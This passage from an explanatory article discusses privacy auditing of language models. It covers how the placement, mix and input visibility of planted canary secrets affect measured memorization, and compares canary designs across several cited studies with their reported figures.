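In another case, Cooper and colleagues searched for a short prompt that would make Llama 2 13B produce a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They found one, but the method worked equally well for a remark that a basketball player made long after the model's training ended. An attacker must also know the text before searching for a prompt, so the method does not reveal unknown secrets.

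A text can also be clearly memorized but practically impossible to extract. For 50-token passages from books, the team found that a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ could be enough to show that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a passage. That corresponds to a high average probability of about 29% per token, but at a billion attempts per second, the model would need about 22 billion years to have an even chance of producing the passage. The team therefore calls a text extractable only if the comparison supports memorization and the model is nearly certain to produce the text within a realistic number of attempts.

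## How the way canaries are inserted changes their rank

A canary's rank depends on more than the number of copies a tester inserts. Schwarzschild and colleagues varied when the copies appeared in training, which other canaries appeared with them, and whether the model could read the secret in its input. Each change could shift median exposure by more than nine points, even with the same number of copies.

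Their training examples have two parts, an input and a target response. The model reads both but is trained to predict only the target. In the simplest task, the input is a roughly written email and the target is a polished version that ends with the sender's name and a random four-digit code. In other tasks, the models classify bank customers' questions, answer questions about financial tables or locate items in screenshots. To test for memorization, the researchers hid the code, gave the model the rest of the input and ranked the true code against the alternatives.

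Canaries replaced ordinary examples, so the length of training stayed the same. For the bank questions, the researchers planted 64 canaries among 10,003 examples and fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. Median exposure was 0.98 without canaries in training. With copies spread evenly through training, it was 3.95 for four copies and 8.90 for eight, and it reached the maximum of 13.29 for 16.

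### When the copies appear

In the email task, moving a canary's eight copies from the first fifth of training to the last fifth raised median exposure from 3.26 to 6.80 in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The result was similar on the financial questions, with a 14-billion-parameter model and 16 copies of each canary. The researchers placed each canary early in one run and late in another, and exposure was higher with late placement in 87 of 96 comparisons. With early placement, median exposure was between 0.66 and 1.10, about what chance would produce.

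Forgetting is a plausible explanation, since the model has less time to lose what it learned late. But the result also depends on the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model. The table shows median exposure for eight copies in the bank task.

| Position of the copies | Constant learning rate | Decaying learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth of training | 3.68 | 8.76 |
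| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 |
| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 |

The decaying learning rate followed a cosine curve. If it fell to zero, its average in the first fifth of training was about 30 times that in the last fifth. Canary copies inserted late would then have changed the model very little, which could outweigh the shorter time the model had to forget them.

The decaying learning rate also started at twice the constant rate, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the decay. The screenshot experiments used the same peak rate for both schedules and trained all the timing groups together. Later placement again raised exposure under a constant rate and lowered it under a decaying one, in all four models and every repetition. In one of these models, canaries whose two copies were 125 updates apart had higher exposure than those whose copies were 16 updates apart, perhaps because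 the first copy came when the learning rate was higher.

A real record can appear anywhere in the training data. Suppose an auditor plants eight copies of each canary near the end of a run with a decaying learning rate and finds a median exposure of 1.32. The auditor might conclude that eight copies are harmless, although a customer whose record appeared eight times near the start could be at much greater risk. With a constant learning rate, planting the canaries early could lead to the same mistake.

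### Which other canaries are present

When all 64 canaries in the bank task had four copies, their median exposure was 3.36. The researchers then gave three quarters of the canaries 16, 32 or 64 copies and left the rest at four, rotating the copy counts across four runs so that every canary had four copies in one of them. The median exposure of the four-copy canaries rose to 13.29.

The mixed runs contained 1,856 canary examples, compared with 256 in the original run, so the increase in exposure could have come from the total amount of canary training, from the heavily repeated canaries in particular, or from having fewer ordinary examples. A screenshot experiment kept the original canaries in the same positions and added others with eight or 16 copies. Median exposure rose from 4.11 to 6.99 for canaries with one copy and from 9.97 to the maximum of 14.29 for those with two, but the added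 canaries again increased the total number of canary examples.

Another experiment held the total constant. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on two groups of 64 canaries, with eight copies of each. The first group's final copies always came about 95% of the way through training, while the second group's came at about 90% or 99%. The first group's exposure was higher when the second group's final copies came at 90% rather than 99%. It rose in 86% of paired measurements, with a median gain of 4.77. The experiment cannot show whether the earlier canaries helped the model learn the later ones or the later canaries interfered with the earlier ones.

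A model that has already learned to attach codes to names may learn the next pair faster. To test this, the researchers replaced the repeated second group with 512 different canaries that appeared once each. The first group's median exposure was then 1.16, compared with 1.91 without a second group and 7.21 with the repeated one. Seeing many examples of the format was therefore not enough to raise exposure, but this was a single run, and repeated practice may work differently.

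A model might also learn which codes appeared in training without learning whose they were. If it ranked all 128 planted codes ahead of the others regardless of the customer's name, each code would have an exposure of at least 6.3, with an average of about 7.7. The median of 7.21 could therefore occur without the model linking codes to people. The results at 13.29 do require such a link, because the model can rank different codes first for different customers only if it uses the customers' details.

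These results make it hard to set a safe number of copies. The Gboard and Stack Overflow experiments also mixed canaries repeated very different numbers of times in the same training run, so the heavily repeated canaries may have affected the ranks of the others. But those canaries had little in common beyond being five random words, and the effect may be weaker without a shared format. Business records often share a format. If every support ticket contains a reference number in the same place, training on some tickets could make others easier to memorize.

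Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, found no measurable interaction between ten experiments that they ran within a single pretraining run. To check, they trained an intermediate version of the model on each experiment's data in turn and measured the outcomes of all the experiments. The experiments covered quite different subjects, including mathematical reasoning, poisoned data and canaries. They warn that experiments aimed at similar behaviour may interact, so canaries in the same format could still strongly affect one another.

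### Whether the secret is visible in the input

Showing the model the code in the input during training had the largest effect. In the bank task, median exposure was 1.18 after 64 copies with the code visible, but 13.29 after only 16 copies with the code hidden. The other tasks gave similar results. For the financial questions, the median was 0.87 after 512 copies with visible codes.

The models had learned to copy the code from the input rather than associate it with the rest of the record. When the researchers replaced the code in the input with a different one, GPT-OSS-20B wrote the new code every time. Copying may also have required little learning, since two Qwen models could reproduce all 256 test codes from the input before any fine-tuning. If a model can already predict the target by copying, training has little error to correct and so has little effect on the link between the code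 and the name.

Which type of canary a real record resembles depends on how the developer prepares the data. Suppose a company fine-tunes an assistant on customer emails and its agents' replies. If a customer gives an account number and the agent repeats it, the record resembles a visible-code canary. If the agent instead looks the number up in a database that is missing from the training input, it resembles a hidden-code canary. An audit that used only visible codes could find ranks near chance and miss the risk to numbers that agents looked up, while one that used only hidden codes could exaggerate the risk to numbers that customers gave.

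The researchers also gave the models encoded versions of the codes. One method adds each digit to the one before it, keeps the last digit of the sum and replaces the resulting digits with fruit names, so 2893 becomes "cherry apple kiwi cherry". The input still determines the code, but the model can't copy it directly. With 16 or more copies in the email task, exposure in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B was between its values in the visible and hidden conditions.

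In the screenshot task, reversing the order of characters gave a median exposure between 1.2 and 1.9 after four copies. Shifting each character four places through the alphabet or the digits gave 3.05, combining that shift with a full reversal gave 8.76, and hiding the code gave 14.29. Models tended to retain more when the answer was harder to derive from the input, although the experiment did not measure difficulty directly.

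Tests with encoded codes also show that hiding the input can conceal memorization. After training on 64 copies of each code in binary form, two Qwen models recovered all 64 planted codes from their binary versions but none of 256 new codes. They had largely memorized pairs of inputs and codes instead of learning the conversion. In further runs with 128 to 512 copies, the models again recovered every planted code from its binary version, but none of the codes ranked first when the binary version was hidden.

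A rank near chance is therefore only weak evidence against memorization. It shows little sign of a link between the secret and one particular prompt, after one arrangement of training. A rank near 1 is more robust evidence that the secret influenced the model, because the false positive rate depends on the random draw of the code, not on the choice of prompt or training arrangement. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing with the secret visible, hidden and replaced, and reporting the learning-rate schedule and the timing of the copies.

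### Canaries that are easier to detect

Some canaries reveal more memorization than others after the same training. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* that developers who plant random tokens underestimate leakage, because attackers look for the text that is easiest to extract. They made each canary by adding a secret, usually a single token, to the end of an ordinary text from a test set. The fine-tuned models trained on each canary about once.

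They compared random tokens with four alternatives: the rarest tokens in the dataset, unlikely pairs of tokens, the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability, and new tokens added to the model's vocabulary. A new token occurs nowhere else, so the model can learn to predict it only from the canaries.

The measure is the share of planted canaries that a test detects at a 1% false positive rate. The test flags a canary if its loss is below a threshold that only 1% of held-out canaries fall below. A detected canary therefore has a rank share below about 1%, or an exposure of at least 6.6. Unlike in the random-sampling test, each held-out canary has its own prefix, which adds some noise to the comparison.

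The table gives the percentage detected for four of the ten models.

| Model | Random token | Rare token | Unlikely pair | Least likely token | New token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.2 | 15.0 | 19.2 | 7.2 | 49.6 |
| Pythia 160M | 1.2 | 22.4 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 60.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 42.8 | 56.0 | 59.0 | 50.4 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.2 | 49.6 | 52.4 | 39.2 | 28.2 |

The best-known result, an increase from 4.2% to 49.6% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, is one of the larger gaps. New tokens outperformed random ones in nine of the ten models but did worse in Llama 3.2 1B. That exception depended on the training settings, since a higher learning rate raised detection of new tokens in Llama from 28.2% to 54.6%. Rare tokens and unlikely pairs outperformed random tokens in all ten models.

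Detection was much weaker when the models trained on the whole text instead of only the secret. No type of canary had a detection rate above 29% in any model. In this setting, the test scored the ordinary opening text along with the secret, which made the measurement noisier, so the models may have retained more than the test detected.

New tokens are useful for checking a formal privacy guarantee, which must hold for any record, however strange. In models trained with an epsilon of 4, new tokens gave an average lower bound on epsilon of about 1, while random tokens gave a bound near zero. But no user's text would contain a new token, so the detection rate doesn't estimate the risk to an ordinary message.

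Bordt and Pawelczyk made a similar comparison while pretraining a model with about 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens. They added secrets of one, eight or 32 tokens to dialogues that appeared one, four or 16 times. Rare tokens leaked most, followed by tokens to which another model assigned low probability and then random tokens. Only rare tokens gave a noticeable signal at one or four copies. However, all 4,000 dialogues in a rare-token group shared the same token, so it could not be a secret specific to one dialogue. The result measures how well training on a dialogue can be detected, not whether private information can be recovered from it.

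### Random words or realistic text

*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) proposes canaries that fall between random tokens and ordinary text. The researchers used Google's Gemma 3 model to write internal emails from a large American energy company and varied the temperature, a setting that gives unlikely words a larger share of the probability when it is raised. The emails are plausible at a temperature of 0.8, but at 2.0 they begin normally and soon become unrelated words.

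The researchers planted 3,000 canaries of each type in the Enron emails, kept another 3,000 for comparison, and fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with LoRA. High-temperature canaries were the easiest to detect. Uniformly random tokens were harder to detect when planted fewer than 30 times, which suggests that the few trainable parameters could not easily learn them. In a smaller version of Gemma 3, the best temperature rose as the researchers trained more parameters. When they trained all the parameters, ten copies were enough for random tokens to also reach the top of the scale.

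A second test used only text generated by the fine-tuned model. The researchers trained another model on 100,000 of these emails and used it to score the original canaries. At a 1% false positive rate, the test detected 32.7% of the canaries generated at a temperature of 2.0 and planted ten times, compared with 17.2% of those generated at 0.8. It detected 12.3% of real Enron emails used as canaries, but only 2.4% of random token strings. Using random strings as canaries would therefore have understated how detectable the real emails were.

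Marek and colleagues also found that text resembling a model's pretraining data can be more exposed than unusual text. In models fine-tuned with an epsilon of 8, their membership attack had an average score of 0.78 on data resembling the pretraining text and 0.73 on other data (0.5 is chance). With prefix tuning, the scores were 0.90 and 0.63, but training only the last layer reversed the order, with scores of 0.70 and 0.87. A random canary is still a useful stress test, but it may not represent the worst case.

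Uniform random words have a statistical advantage because the false positive rate is exact and exposure clearly measures the reduction in guesses needed to find the canary. The tester can also draw millions of alternatives for comparison.

A test with realistic canaries can keep its exact false positive rate if the tester generates planted and held-out texts in the same way and chooses at random which to plant. An unlearned canary is then equally likely to hold any rank among them. But the tester must generate every comparison text, and with 3,000 of them exposure cannot exceed about 11.6. A person could also guess parts of a fluent email without the model, so exposure would no longer measure how much the model reduces the number of guesses needed compared with blind guessing.

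*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* argues that canaries closer to private data may better reassure users that data "like theirs" is safe. This argument applies better to the plausible emails generated at a temperature of 0.8 than to the broken text generated at 2.0, though the broken text was easier to detect. A tester who wants both a demanding test and a representative one may need two sets of canaries.

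Testers can also put a random secret in a realistic record, as Schwarzschild and colleagues did with their codes. They can then rank the secret against known alternatives in a setting closer to real use. However, a realistic record can make the test less sensitive. When Panda and colleagues audited a model trained with differential privacy, the lower bound on epsilon was 0.84 with random opening text and 0.63 with ordinary text. They suggest that ordinary text has natural continuations that compete with the secret. The same competition affects real secrets, so the 0.63 figure may be more relevant to users.

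Random codes are reasonable substitutes for account numbers, but less so for other private facts. A medical diagnosis, for example, can be expressed in many ways and may be partly predictable from the rest of the patient's record. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that a model may not memorize such facts the way it memorizes codes.
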